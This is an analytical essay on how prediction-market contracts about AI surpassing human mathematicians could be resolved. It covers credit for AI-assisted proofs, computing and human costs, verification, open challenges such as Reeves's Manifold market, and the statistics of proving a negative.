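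Formal authorship is easier to check. Metaculus' *When will a computer program be listed as an author* is about a program appearing as an author in the *Annals of Mathematics*, and its forecasters' median was May 2030. But the result can depend on the journal's authorship policy rather than on what AI can do. The *Annals* could refuse to list an AI that proved every theorem in an issue, or allow a mathematician to list a program that did only routine calculations.

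Clay's rules have a similar limitation, since they provide for prizes to people. Clay must also consider whether a solution depends crucially on earlier published insights, and it can include that work's author in the award. For the Riemann hypothesis, Clay might have to decide how to treat an insight from OpenAI's model. If it can't settle who deserves credit, it may award nothing, even for a correct proof.

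Contracts also need a rule for cases where people and AI both prove the same theorem. In the comments on Manifold's *Will AI resolve P vs NP by 2050?*, a trader asked what would happen if a person found the first proof and someone later used AI to find another. The market's creator answered that the market would resolve NO and promised to fix the wording. This rule is sensible for a market about who finds the first proof, but it makes the outcome depend on when people finish as well as on what AI can do. Alessandro Masullo, a mathematician, has been working on his own proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a 940-page manuscript that he says is far from ready. If he had finished a correct version in October, a market with this rule would have resolved NO, even though Claude's ability in November would have been the same.

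### A proof that nobody understands

On the day of the announcement, the Association for Human Mathematics' *AHM Statement on the Announced Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) objected that nobody could claim to understand the proof or take responsibility for it, and that no mathematician could be fully certain it was correct. In the association's view, the hypothesis is valuable because it guided the development of large areas of mathematics, and an unreadable proof doesn't advance understanding in the same way.

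The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof the next day. They didn't mention the association, but their checks answer its doubt about correctness, because a false proof would have had to pass several independently written programs. The checks don't answer the objection about understanding, on which the communities wrote only that they looked forward to mathematicians explaining the new ideas. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard: "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true".

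A contract for a market like Reeves's, which is about solving problems, probably shouldn't require people to understand the proof. That requirement would delay a YES resolution most when AI is furthest ahead, because people will take longest to learn a proof that uses ideas far beyond human mathematics. It would also be hard to say when the requirement had been met, since one expert may follow the argument years before most number theorists can.

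But explaining a proof is part of mathematics too. An AI that can't produce a readable account of its own work lacks a skill that the best human mathematicians have. Terence Tao, whom McBurnett also quotes, wants mathematicians to give less credit for being first and more for "proof digestion", the work of explaining a result and finding the right proof of it. A market on mathematical research as a whole could test for this skill, for example by requiring an account that three named specialists can read and defend without help. The Riemann proof would not have passed that test in early December.

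### What forecasters expected

The proof surprised almost everyone. In November 2025, the median forecast on one Metaculus question was that people or AI would solve the Riemann hypothesis in December 2059, seven years later than the forecast for the Yang–Mills problem. The estimate on another question was still in the 2040s in July 2026 and had fallen only to 2035 just before Alpöge's announcement. Mowshowitz points out that many forecasters don't keep their forecasts up to date, so they probably expected a proof somewhat earlier than these dates. About a month before the announcement, Tao had suggested that people and AI working together might solve it by 2050.

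Claude did no better when a user asked for the chance of a proof within a 40-day window. It answered 0.05% and called any estimate above 0.5% badly miscalibrated. Mowshowitz thinks its biggest mistake was not considering that someone might be asking because the proof already existed.

Traders in landmark markets have the same problem, because people inside a laboratory can know the answer before everyone else. Alpöge's timeline ends on November 16 with the proof of a more general form of the hypothesis, four days before he told the public. During those four days, anyone who knew about the proof could have bought YES shares at prices based on forecasts for the 2030s.

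P versus NP, another Millennium problem, is the question of whether computers can quickly solve every problem whose solutions they can quickly check. After the news, Kalshi's price for a resolution before 2028 rose from 5% to more than 50% within about a week. The odds went from 1:19 to at least even, so traders were treating the Riemann proof as at least nineteen times as likely if someone soon resolves P versus NP as it would be if nobody did. Mowshowitz considers this an overreaction, though he also thinks 5% was too low.

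The contract with the nearest deadline, before 2027, stood at 16% with 37 days left. If the price for before 2028 was about 50%, traders were giving 16 percentage points to the last five weeks of 2026 and only 34 to the whole of 2027. That makes most sense if they suspected that someone already had a proof. The software engineer and writer Patrick McKenzie said he hadn't traded, partly because he doubted that his "whisper network" was better than the buyers'.

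This market pays out if P versus NP is solved, whether or not AI is involved. This removes the dispute over credit, but the price also includes the chance that people solve the problem without AI. Mowshowitz interprets the 16% as the chance that someone verifies a solution by the deadline. Verifying the Riemann proof took one day, but verifying a proof without a Lean version could take years. Traders clearly didn't expect Clay's standard to apply, since under its two-year rule, neither the 2027 nor the 2028 contract could pay out on a proof that nobody had published yet.

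### Half of Yang–Mills

Solving the Yang–Mills problem, from particle physics, requires proving both that a certain kind of quantum theory makes mathematical sense in four dimensions and that it has a "mass gap", meaning its lightest particle has a mass above zero. An AI might prove the first part but not the second.

Clay considers only complete solutions, so this half wouldn't qualify for its prize, and a market on the full problem should stay open too. Resolving the market at 50% would be hard to justify because nobody knows whether the two parts are equally hard. That figure overstates the progress if the mass gap is much harder, but it could be too low if the existence proof supplies the main tools for proving the mass gap.

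The market is harder to resolve if a human mathematician then proves the mass gap using the AI's result. The problem would then be solved, but only partly by AI. A contract could credit whoever completes the last step, which would ignore the AI's contribution, or it could require AI to have done every part. As with a list of open problems, the simplest fix is to name exact statements, here existence and the mass gap, and resolve each separately.

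### From one theorem to mathematics

The Riemann proof is very strong evidence of what AI can achieve at its best, because mathematicians had been looking for one since 1859. But a mathematician working with an AI found it, so it shows more directly that people with AI can outperform people without it than that AI can do so on its own.

One advantage of this landmark is that people chose it before they knew the result. In a post that Mowshowitz quotes, Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that earlier AI results could have come from famous problems that happened to be easy for machines, whereas people had been naming the Riemann hypothesis as a warning sign for decades. The hypothesis may still have been easier than anyone thought, or unusually well suited to AI. Häggström regards such explanations as mostly a way to avoid an uncomfortable conclusion about AI's general abilities. But the possibility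 matters for a contract, because a trader who bet on all of mathematics needs evidence about more than one theorem.

Suppose a trader thinks there is a 20% chance that AI is better than the best mathematicians on a typical problem. She gives a superior AI a 60% chance of proving the Riemann hypothesis before the market expires, and an inferior one a 10% chance. If AI proves it by then, her estimate that AI is superior rises to 0.12/(0.12 + 0.08), or 60%. If not, her estimate falls to 0.08/(0.08 + 0.72), or 10%. The proof would be strong evidence, but by her estimates, a market that resolved to "yes" because of it would have a 40% chance of being wrong.

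Failure to prove a famous theorem can be even weaker evidence. An AI might surpass every mathematician in every field and still not resolve P versus NP, because the problem could be too hard for anyone or impossible to settle from the usual axioms. A contract that requires a proof of one particular theorem might therefore never resolve YES, even if AI is superhuman at mathematics.

Requiring several landmarks from different fields, but not every one listed, would help with both problems. The contract should also specify whether one system must do all the work. By December 2026, AI had helped solve a famous problem about fluids and the most famous problem about primes, but OpenAI's system helped with the first and Anthropic's with the second. A market on "AI" can count both results, but resolving a market on whether any single system is superhuman would require knowing how each system would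 have done on the other's problem.

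## Evidence from cost and speed

Reeves's market on Manifold requires AI to dominate the best humans "on all metrics", including cost and speed. If the outcome depends on cost, Reeves promises to find an authoritative source for the market value of mathematicians' time. To compare the cost of proving a theorem, he would also need to know how many hours a person takes to prove it, which mathematicians rarely record, and how much the AI's proof cost, which can vary more than a hundredfold depending on the accounting method.

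### What goes on the bill

Adamczewski and Bloom published unusually complete cost figures for FrontierMath Erdős, the set of 68 open conjectures on which GPT-6 Astra scored 3%. Each model had one attempt at each conjecture, with limits of $300 and 72 hours of working time. Astra's two successful attempts cost $218 and $247, but the other 66 failed. At $300 each, all 68 attempts would cost about $20,000, or about $10,000 per solution. They then gave Astra many more attempts, some with larger budgets, and it ended up with five solutions for more than $220,000, or more than $44,000 each.

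A contract has to specify whether failed attempts count toward the cost. They should, because a mathematician's salary also covers time spent on problems she fails to solve. Developers follow no common rule. *h1* (2026), a paper on automated theorem proving, compares systems on 672 competition problems and notes that one developer reported the total cost of a whole run, while another at first reported the cost per problem solved.

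The choice of price list can also change the result. OpenAI hadn't published Astra's prices when Adamczewski and Bloom ran their test, so they measured its spending at GPT-5.6 Sol's prices. Astra's actual prices were about twice as high. Attempts that should have stopped at $300 had used $545 to $572. Astra's disproof of a 1931 conjecture, which had seemed to fit the budget, had cost $405, so they left it out of the score. A market on the number of solutions under $300 would have resolved to three at Sol's prices and two at Astra's.

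The price a customer pays can also be far from the cost of the computing. *Trustworthy Numerical Software in the Age of AI* (2026) discusses turning textbook mathematics into a form that a computer can check, which typically takes an AI agent two to three months per book. Six subscriptions for that long would cost $2,400 to $3,600. Under usage-based pricing, a month of nonstop work would cost about $70,000 at the rate of one of the project's 13-hour runs. OpenAI gives 100,000 scientists and mathematicians free access to its best ChatGPT models, and at a price of zero, AI would be cheaper than any salaried mathematician.

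Outsiders can't see what computing costs a laboratory, so the fairest figure is probably the developer's public usage price on a date named in the contract. The contract should include a copy of the price list. *LEVER* (2026), another paper on theorem proving, ranks problems by cost using prices that are no longer available.

An unreleased model has no public price, so its developer has to use another model's. In August, OpenAI wrote that finding its ten solutions would cost "roughly $2,000 at Sol API rates". The natural reading is $2,000 in total, or $200 per solution, but Willison took it to mean up to $2,000 for each. theHigherGeometer passed on a rumor that OpenAI tried about 500 problems. If that is right and every attempt cost the same, each solution cost $10,000 at $200 per attempt, or $100,000 at $2,000 per attempt, counting failed attempts. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model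 Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* quotes OpenAI's Noam Brown, who confirmed that the company had tried other major problems without success and said it hadn't spent a lot on each.

The cost of training is harder to assign to any particular theorem. Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI's IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math* says that three researchers spent two months on the final push for the 2025 Olympiad gold, using methods and equipment that OpenAI already had. The cost per problem is very high if all of that is assigned to the contest's six problems, but close to zero if it is spread over everything the same methods later made possible. We don't normally count a mathematician's schooling in the cost of her proofs, so a contract can reasonably leave out general training for both humans and AI. It should still count any training aimed at the contract's own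 problems.

### The October results against a salary

OpenAI's October release, with 372 results from about 4,000 problems, has enough figures for a rough comparison with people. According to OpenAI, the average result used about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking. Leech and colleagues estimate that this costs very roughly $100 to $1,000. The range is plausible, since *QED* (2026), a paper on an open-source theorem prover, reports costs of about $50 to $1,000 per case, though some cases contain several open problems.

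Those figures cover only successes. If all 4,000 attempts cost the same, which OpenAI hasn't confirmed, the whole effort cost between $400,000 and $4 million.

| What the bill includes | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attempts only, per result | $100 | $1,000 |
| All attempts, per result | $1,075 | $10,750 |
| All attempts, per full solution | $1,710 | $17,100 |

The cost comparison depends on how long a mathematician would take to get each result. In Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived*, the mathematician Javier Gómez-Serrano says that an expert might have obtained any one of his team's 2025 AI results in a few months of work. Many of the October results look harder, so three months per result is probably an underestimate. If three months is right, $17,100 works out to $5,700 a month, and AI is cheaper than any mathematician who costs more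 than that to employ.

Suppose, for illustration, that a mathematician costs $10,000 a month in salary and benefits. Three months of work then costs $30,000, and AI is cheaper in every row of the table.

The result can change if failures cost more than successes. In the Erdős test, Astra's failed attempts used about 2.4 times as much computing as its two counted successes, because they ran until the budget was gone. If the same ratio held in October, a full solution cost between $3,900 and $38,800, and the mathematician is cheaper at the top of that range. But mathematicians also fail, and if the expert solves only one such problem in four, each of the expert's solutions costs $120,000, which makes AI cheaper across the whole range.

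Even with an authoritative source for wages, Reeves would have to choose among several prices. A university salary pays for teaching as well as research, so if research takes half of someone's working time, an hour of research costs twice the hourly wage. A company may pay the same person much more. Ernest Ryu, who proved a decades-old conjecture with help from ChatGPT, took leave from the University of California, Los Angeles, to work at OpenAI. Reeves's comparator, a team of Fields medalists, has no market hourly rate, because nobody hires them by the hour to prove theorems.

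The comparison also covers only problems that the AI solved. It includes no AI price for the roughly 3,600 others, some of which a specialist might solve for $30,000. The AI's lower cost on 372 problems therefore falls well short of dominance.

### The most expensive proofs

The three-hour average doesn't describe the hardest work in the release. OpenAI says the quasi-Riemann result didn't come from its standard procedure, and Leech and colleagues infer that it took far more computing. Laboratories don't always disclose such costs. OpenAI didn't say what its 2025 Olympiad result had cost per problem when Gary Marcus asked, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's math gold hints that AI may soon tackle even longer*.

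OpenAI reported that its agents finished the Navier–Stokes proof about 88 hours after it launched the first of them, and that the Lean version took another 17 hours. If all of the roughly 10,000 agents ran for the full 88 hours, they did 880,000 agent-hours of work, or about a century of nonstop work by one agent. ClawBeat's *OpenAI's secret model settles a $1M math problem* (2026), a summary on a news aggregator, reports that OpenAI put the cost of the computing in the millions of dollars, which is more than the $1 million prize for solving the problem.

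The AI's cost may still be less than what people spent. Mathematicians worked on the question for roughly 90 years, and if an average of ten worked on it full time at $120,000 a year, their failed attempts cost $108 million in today's wages. But the AI had learned from their papers, so it would be odd to count that cost only on the human side.

Speed raises a similar problem, because a laboratory can increase it by spending more. The laboratory might beat humans on time with 10,000 agents and on cost with a single slow agent, without doing both in the same run. If a contract requires both, a single run should have to meet both requirements.

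The contract's deadline can also decide which side solves more problems. Suppose an AI solves 9% of a list within a day and no more however long it runs, while specialists solve none in a day and 20% in a year. The AI is far ahead under a one-day deadline but well behind under a one-year one.

### The cost of checking and explaining

Human labor can cost much more than the computing it supports. In October, First Proof (2026) tested five AI systems on ten research problems whose known solutions were at most 12 pages long. GPT-6 Astra, tested directly, got seven right for $36 in total. Thirty experts then met for two days to grade the solutions, which comes to 60 expert-days for at most 50 submissions. At $500 a day, which matches the assumed $10,000 a month, the grading would have cost $30,000, or at least $600 per submission, compared with $3.60 per problem for Astra's computing.

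Referees check human papers too, so the cost of AI proofs should include only the extra checking they need. They may need a lot, because models produce proofs quickly and still write them up poorly. Reviewers found that only four of Astra's ten solutions cited earlier work adequately. If each of the 372 October results took ten expert-days to check, the total would be $1.86 million, which is within the range for the computing cost.

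Lean reduces the human work of checking proofs, because a program can do some of it. But in FrontierMath Erdős, Astra had to write its proofs in Lean within the same $300 budget, sometimes after rebuilding standard results that Lean's library lacks. A model might therefore find a correct argument and run out of money before it finishes the Lean proof. Adamczewski and Bloom warn that their scores may substantially underestimate mathematical ability for this reason. Human mathematicians don't have to do this extra work when they publish in ordinary language.

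Explaining the results is a separate job. Bloom wrote informal accounts of Astra's five solutions, which he and Adamczewski call placeholders until experts prepare proper papers. OpenAI plans to fund workshops and conferences on understanding major AI results. A market on problem solving should count the cost of whatever checking was needed to accept the proof, but not the cost of explaining it, which the contract doesn't require. A market on research as a whole should count both.

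### Mathematicians without AI

Every comparison so far assumes we know what a person can do without AI, but mathematicians who work without it are becoming hard to find. Gómez-Serrano estimates that he spends about two-thirds of his time using AI. The mathematician Geordie Williamson told Quanta Magazine that he can do an experiment in 20 minutes that would have taken him two weeks two years earlier, though most of these experiments don't work. Willison notes that OpenAI's human rivals on Navier–Stokes, Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, had also used AI extensively for almost a year.

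A contract can use the historical record as its baseline for unaided humans. The record is large, free and contains no help from modern AI. For example, djbinder's list of famous problems shows how many the whole profession resolved in each year since 1992. But the record shows when problems were solved, not how many hours people spent on them. The conjecture Ryu proved had been open for 42 years. He proved a simplified version in about 12 hours of work with ChatGPT and the rest a few days later. Comparing 42 years with a week would make AI look about two thousand times faster than people, although hardly anyone spent those decades working on the problem and Ryu himself had attempted it only a few times.

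The alternative is to stage a contest in which people work without AI, as Epoch AI did for an afternoon. Both sides get the same problems, and the organizers can record hours and failures directly. At research level, paying one specialist for three months on each of 30 open problems would cost $900,000 at the assumed rate, and the organizers couldn't watch 30 people for that long to make sure none of them used AI.

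A staged contest will also get less informative each year. A mathematician who has relied on AI since graduate school may do worse without it than her predecessors did, which would make AI look better even if it hadn't improved. The rules would have to specify which tools count as AI, because ordinary search engines now return AI-written answers.

For a market on how quickly open problems are solved, the historical record is a better baseline than a staged contest, because it covers the whole profession and nobody has to monitor it. Comparing costs, however, requires a contest, ideally one held before trading opens so that its result stays fixed.

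### A cap, a ratio or no clause

The clause closest to Reeves's rule would divide the AI's cost per solution by the human cost and require a ratio below one. This tests the claim that traders care about, but nobody knows the human cost. In the October example, the verdict changed twice depending on assumptions about failure that no trader could check. A ratio clause would probably cause a dispute whenever the contract's other conditions for YES were met.

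If the market sets a spending cap, the resolver needs to know only what the AI cost to run. FrontierMath Erdős shows that this works when an independent group runs the test. The level of the cap still matters, because AI can solve more problems with a larger budget. Astra solved five of the Erdős conjectures, but three of them cost at least $363 every time, so a strict $300 cap would have excluded them. A cap can also become too easy to meet as prices fall. In First Proof's previous batch, the single-model test cost $117 and got two fewer problems right than Astra did for $36.

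There are also good reasons to leave cost out of the criteria. If the question is whether AI can prove a theorem that people couldn't, the Navier–Stokes proof counts whether it cost $1,000 or $10 million. The resolver also wouldn't have to audit a laboratory's private accounts. And because prices are falling, a proof that is too expensive this year may soon be cheap enough to qualify, so a cost limit in a market with a distant expiry may only delay a YES resolution. But without a limit, the outcome depends partly on how much a company is willing to spend.

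For a fixed list of problems with an independent tester, a cost cap is the best choice. It should cover all attempts, use a dated price list and be paired with a time limit. The market's author can set it near what a specialist's time would cost, such as $30,000 per problem, which gives a rough comparison with humans that the resolver doesn't have to measure. At that rate, the cap for the 68 Erdős conjectures would be about $2 million, roughly nine times what Adamczewski and Bloom spent. For a market on a single famous theorem, where the evidence will come from a laboratory's own announcement, leaving cost out is better.

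## Evidence from open challenges, and the problem of proving a negative

A fixed list of problems, however long, leaves out most of the problems that people can solve. An open challenge invites anyone to submit a problem that a person can solve and the AI can't. The organizer doesn't have to guess where the AI is weak, because people who doubt that it is superhuman have a reason to look for its weaknesses.

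One fair counterexample refutes the claim that AI can solve everything people can, but no list of successes proves it, since the next problem might be the exception. Similarly, one success refutes a claim that AI cannot do something, but no number of failures proves it, because a better model or prompt might work. For example, Claude failed to resolve the Riemann hypothesis in August 2026 but helped to prove it in November.

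Aaronson (2026), in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, recalls that twenty years ago he and his most skeptical colleagues would have agreed to panic when AI solved a Millennium problem. He now complains of a "neverending shell game" in which skeptics answer each success by naming the next thing AI hasn't done. A contract about one theorem prevents this by fixing the test before trading starts, but the terms of a contract about *every* problem let anyone holding NO name a new problem at any time.

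### One man against three models

In December 2025, Daniel Reeves opened a Manifold market, *Does AI Pareto-dominate technical but non-mathematician humans at math?*, that compared AI with himself, a much lower bar than a team of Fields medalists. Reeves has a doctorate in algorithmic game theory and does mathematics for fun, but he considers himself pretty average at it among his friends. Commenters had until January 10, 2026 to pose a problem that he could solve and the leading AI models couldn't. The market would resolve NO if anyone did, and YES otherwise. Reeves didn't bet. He announced the challenge in *Like Chess and Go, All of Math Is About To Fall*, an issue of his newsletter AGI Friday, and put the chance that nobody would find such a problem at 67%.

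The models were those that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google offered on their mid-priced subscriptions, which were then GPT-5.2 Thinking, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Only one of them had to succeed. They could write and run code, and Reeves would run it on his own computer if it needed more computing power than they had. But they had to be right the first time. Even asking "are you sure?" counted as help, unless Reeves was certain that he would have made the same mistake and needed the same nudge. He never settled whether they could search the web. He planned to tell them not to, but he also considered allowing it and accepting only problems whose answers couldn't be googled.

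Reeves gave himself more help than he gave the models. He could take hints from people and use AI. He would then judge whether he had contributed meaningfully himself, and whether he would have reached the answer alone in about two full days of work.

On the last day for submissions, a trader named Isaac King asked about a problem that Reeves would almost certainly get right and the AIs would get right only 10% of the time. Reeves suggested that an AI should pass if it was right in more than half of fresh sessions. Another trader asked how reliable Reeves was in a fresh session. Nobody can measure that, because he would remember the problem from the previous session. Reeves then suggested resolving the market to a percentage instead, using the best model's success rate on the problem that was hardest for the AI among those he could reliably solve.

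A YES share can pay very different amounts under the two proposals. If the best model solves the hardest problem 60% of the time, the share pays a dollar under the threshold and 60 cents under the percentage rule. If the model solves it 10% of the time, the share pays nothing under the threshold and 10 cents under the percentage rule. By February, Reeves had added neither proposal to the market's official rules.

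### Splitting digits

A trader called TotalVerb supplied the problem that nearly decided the market. It asks for a proof that any whole number can be reduced to a single digit in at most three steps, where each step puts plus signs between some of the number's digits and adds up the pieces. For example, one step can turn 124 into 12 + 4 = 16.

Reeves first thought he had disproved it. Adding all the digits separately gives the smallest possible total, and he could construct a huge number for which doing that took more than three steps. But the smallest total doesn't always lead to a single digit in the fewest steps. For a 1 followed by twenty-two 9s, adding every digit separately gives 199, then 19, then 10, then 1, which is four steps. Keeping the first two digits together as 19 gives 208, then 10, then 1, which is three.

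The proof he ended up with generalizes this trick. Let S be the sum of all the digits. If S is below 100, adding all the digits three times is enough, because the totals are at most 99, then 18, then 9. If S is 100 or more, the aim is to make the first total consist almost entirely of zeros:

- Joining two neighboring digits *a* and *b* replaces *a* + *b* with 10*a* + *b*, which raises the total by 9*a*, or at most 81.
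- Let T be the next number above S that is a 1 or a 2 followed only by zeros. T is never more than 5S.
- By choosing which digits to pair, you can always raise the total to at least 5.5S − 40.5. This is more than 5S whenever S is above 81, so the total can always pass T.
- If you join the pairs one at a time, the total rises by at most 81 each time, so it must at some point land between T and T + 80.

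That total starts with a 1 or a 2, followed by possibly some zeros and then a two-digit ending no larger than 80. Its digits add up to at most 18, and adding the digits of that sum gives a single digit.

Mathematicians already knew the result. Butler, Graham and Stong (2015), in *Partition and sum is fast*, proved that three steps are enough in every base from 3 up, and two in binary. Their argument shows that the smallest number that needs all three steps in decimal is 289. Twitch Solves ISL's *ToT Spring 2010 S-A7* gives a solution to an easier competition version that allows five steps.

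The undecided rule about web search therefore mattered a lot. GPT-5.2 found the published result when it searched, but TotalVerb couldn't get a proof from either GPT-5.2 or Gemini without searching, and Reeves found Claude "pretty hopeless". Reeves thought GPT-5.2 might prove the claim if he typed only encouragement such as "keep going", and he asked TotalVerb to check a proof it had written without human ideas. TotalVerb found that the proof's main step was false. It implied that some very long numbers could drop to two digits in one step, but a string of 102 ones can't give a total below 102. The proof used the fact that joining digits raises the total by multiples of 9, but it lacked the idea of aiming for a total that is mostly zeros, and TotalVerb compared it to the work of a student running out of time in an exam.

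This may not be a real counterexample, because Reeves wasn't sure he had solved the problem himself. He had been stuck, and he found his proof through a long discussion with GPT-5.2 in which he felt that all the good ideas came from the AI.

### 25% or 75%

On January 23, Reeves estimated a 50% chance that he had contributed meaningfully and a 50% chance that he could have found the proof alone in two days. He asked whether that was an argument for resolving the market at 25%. A trader replied that the same numbers gave 75%.

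Both of them multiplied 0.5 by 0.5, but one was calculating Reeves's chance of winning and the other was calculating the AI's. If Reeves beats the AI only when *both* conditions hold, his chance of winning is 25%, so YES is worth 75 cents. If *either* condition is enough, the AI wins only when both fail, so YES is worth 25 cents.

The trader's reading fits the text better. The rule uses "and" to join two conditions, that Reeves contributed and that he would have succeeded alone, and then says, "If so, it counts as human victory". That reading also makes more sense, because someone who adds one useful remark to a proof he could never have found hasn't shown that he can solve the problem.

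The trader also doubted that the two conditions were independent, and they probably weren't. If Reeves could have found the proof alone, he is more likely to have contributed to it. Suppose the chance that he contributed is then 80%. Both conditions hold with probability 0.5 × 0.8, or 40%, and both fail with the same probability. The market should resolve at 60% if he must meet both conditions and 40% if either is enough, so the disagreement shrinks from 50 points to 20.

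A human win also requires the models to fail. If there were a 20% chance that GPT-5.2 could reliably prove the result on its own, independent of the other two conditions, the original figures would rise from 75% and 25% to 80% and 40%.

On February 7, the market was still unresolved on Manifold, at 28%. Reeves listed it as still open in June, at 29%, five months after submissions closed. Both prices are close to the figure Reeves proposed and far from the trader's, which suggests that people were forecasting Reeves's decision more than GPT-5.2's ability.

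### What 300 successes show

Suppose that a resolver draws *n* problems at random from a large pool and the AI solves all of them. If it fails on a fraction *p* of the pool, the chance of such a run is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on *p* is the failure rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the bound is about 3/n. After 300 successes in a row, the AI could still be failing on 1% of the pool, which would be 1,000 counterexamples in a pool of 100,000 problems. Lowering the bound to 0.1% takes 3,000 successes in a row, and no finite number lowers it to zero.

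A single failure among the 300 would raise the upper bound on AI's failure rate only from 1% to about 1.6%, but it would refute the claim that AI can solve *every* problem. A contract about the typical problem should therefore use a random sample, while one about every problem can use a sample only to look for counterexamples.

Small samples leave the failure rate very uncertain. First Proof comes fairly close to a neutral sample, because researchers contributed questions from their own unpublished work rather than ones designed to defeat a model. *For centuries, math has been a human endeavor* (Johnson, 2026) reports that four AI systems between them passed seven of the ten problems in the second round. Even if those ten were a random draw, the 95% upper bound on the systems' combined failure rate would be about 61%.

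The bound also applies only to the pool, so a perfect record on one-page questions with short answers does not measure performance on work that takes weeks. A trader called ItsMe made this objection to Reeves's whole experiment. ItsMe thought that people were still much better at open-ended mathematical work, but that quick, self-contained problems could no longer show this.

To demonstrate, ItsMe proposed a grid of triangles that rotate when a laser bounces off them, and asked whether the system could carry out any computation and, if so, how it would multiply 11 by 37. King pointed out that the multiplication could be done trivially by rotating triangles by hand and counting them. Reeves thought that the question was underspecified and that he couldn't improve on Gemini's answer. ItsMe may still have been right about open-ended work, but a challenge that needs a clear winner will tend to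 exclude such work.

The bound also doesn't show how AI compares with people. An AI that fails on 1% of a pool is far ahead of the best specialists if they fail on 40%, and behind them if they fail on 0.1%.

### When the challengers choose

The calculation doesn't work when challengers choose the problems, because they don't choose at random. Suppose an AI fails on one problem in 10,000. A random sample of 300 has only a 3% chance of including a failure, but someone who knows how the model tends to behave may find one in an afternoon. That failure is a real counterexample, but it is almost no evidence of how often the model fails.

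How strongly a failed search counts as evidence depends on how good the challengers are. Suppose a resolver thinks there is a 50% chance that a fair counterexample exists, and 20 people search independently without success. If each had a 10% chance of finding one that existed, all 20 would miss it with probability 0.9²⁰, or 12%, and the resolver should lower the 50% to about 11%. If each had only a 1% chance, the resolver should lower it to 45%. Reeves's market had 60 traders, but nobody knows how many of them spent even an hour looking.

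A challenge is better evidence when experts make a serious effort. Scientific American reports that mathematicians at a 2025 meeting spent two days putting professor-level questions to o4-mini, and were stunned that it could answer some of the hardest solvable problems in the field. According to InsideHook, the organizers offered mathematicians an incentive to come up with problems.

Challengers can also start from the answer, which gives them an advantage unrelated to ability. Someone can multiply two enormous prime numbers and ask the AI to recover them, which she couldn't do herself if she hadn't chosen them. This concern comes up in the discussion under *What AI scores (while we can still keep score)*, about the reverse test, in which an AI sets an exam for human experts. One commenter mentions the "Jewish problems", which Soviet examiners used to keep Jewish applicants out of Moscow's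 best mathematics department. These problems had short solutions that were extremely hard to find. Another contributor proposes that whoever sets the test must be able to solve it without the answer key. Reeves's challenge already had this protection, since a problem counted only if he could solve it himself.

His Manifold market on superhuman mathematics seems to forbid challenges of this kind, because it requires the posing of each question to be "non-adversarial". If that rule covers the choice of problem, traders can't pick problems on the grounds that the AI fails on them, and they have no other reason to submit any. The rule makes more sense if it covers only the wording. A contract should let challengers look for weaknesses as hard as they like, but require them to state each problem plainly.

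### What a failure shows

Reeves's lake puzzle shows how hard it can be to separate misleading wording from a fair test. Swarna is swimming in a circular lake while Chuck, who can't enter the water, chases her along the shore. The solver must find how fast she has to swim, relative to his running speed, to escape. If she swims at more than about 22% of his speed, she can escape by swimming in a small circle until he is directly opposite and then leaving the circle at a tangent. The tempting answer is to head straight for the nearest shore from that point, which requires about 24%. All three models gave the tempting answer first and corrected themselves when told that a better one existed. Reeves thought he would have done the same, so by his rules the puzzle was a draw.

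But being misled in this way is often a mathematical failure. Epoch AI describes a FrontierMath problem whose author thinks models get it wrong because they make a plausible assumption without trying to prove it. When he met the problem in his own research, he had to try to prove the assumption, and the truth turned out to be subtler. That mistake should count against an AI, because checking assumptions is much of what mathematicians do. A reasonable rule would exclude questions with ambiguous wording but keep those that are merely easy to get wrong through carelessness.

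Some failures aren't about mathematics. In August 2026, Reeves reported in AGI Friday's *Fable Falls On Its Face* that Claude Fable had miscounted the fingers in a picture of a hand and missed the joke in a mathematical meme that depends on reading "0!" as zero factorial, which equals 1. The same model had resolved the Jacobian conjecture, a famous problem about polynomials, a few weeks earlier. Reeves's challenge excluded failures to read a diagram, so the finger error wouldn't have qualified. A commenter couldn't reproduce the miscount and got the right number of fingers from Fable at every effort setting, though it still missed the joke. OpenAI's Sol understood the meme on some trials and not on others.

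One failed run is therefore weak evidence that a model cannot solve a problem. Garry's List's *GPT-5.4 Cracked a 20-Year Math Problem* reports that GPT-5.4 solved a problem by the mathematician Bartosz Naskręcki in one of 11 attempts. If that was its true success rate, a challenge with a single run would record a failure 91% of the time. The model fails on this problem under Reeves's 50% threshold but passes under a rule that only requires it to be able to solve the problem.

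Checking a threshold also takes more runs than one might expect. In ten runs, a model with a true success rate of 40% gets more than half right about 17% of the time, and a model with a true rate of 60% fails to get more than half right about 37% of the time. As with benchmarks, the contract needs to fix the number of runs.

Elicitation can bias the result in either direction. In the first round of First Proof, in February 2026, OpenAI used human judgment to choose the best of a few attempts on some problems. A review of AI news on the website of Anthropic (2026), a competitor of OpenAI, points out that the prompt for one problem suggested what type of argument to use, so the AI had to carry out a strategy rather than find one. Nature reports that the organizers ran the models themselves, without human help, in the second round. Reeves's challenge had the opposite bias, because he could take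 hints and the models couldn't.

Too little elicitation makes an AI look weaker than it is. With a longer run or a different prompt, OpenAI's unreleased model might have solved many of the roughly 3,600 problems it failed to solve in October. Outsiders can't easily judge whether it would have, because Leech and colleagues found that OpenAI had published its prompts for only ten of the proofs.

Selective reporting also biases the evidence. Terence Tao warned in January 2026 that AI's failures on open problems rarely get published while its successes go viral (The Decoder, *GPT-5.2 Pro solves another Erdős problem*). A database of attempts at the time showed success rates of one to two percent. An open challenge has the reverse bias, because a trader holding NO has no reason to mention the problems the AI solved before she found one it couldn't. This doesn't matter for a claim about every problem,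 but it would make an estimate of the typical success rate too low.

Unreleased models make it hardest to prove a negative. Anyone can check a counterexample against a public model, as TotalVerb and Reeves both did. But if secret models are eligible, as in Reeves's market on superhuman mathematics, a YES trader can answer every counterexample by suggesting that some laboratory has a model that would solve it. Litt's market on Manifold counts only publicly available tools, which makes it possible to establish NO but leaves out what a laboratory may have achieved in private. A compromise is to let a laboratory enter an unreleased model before the challenge opens, if an outsider can run it on every submission.

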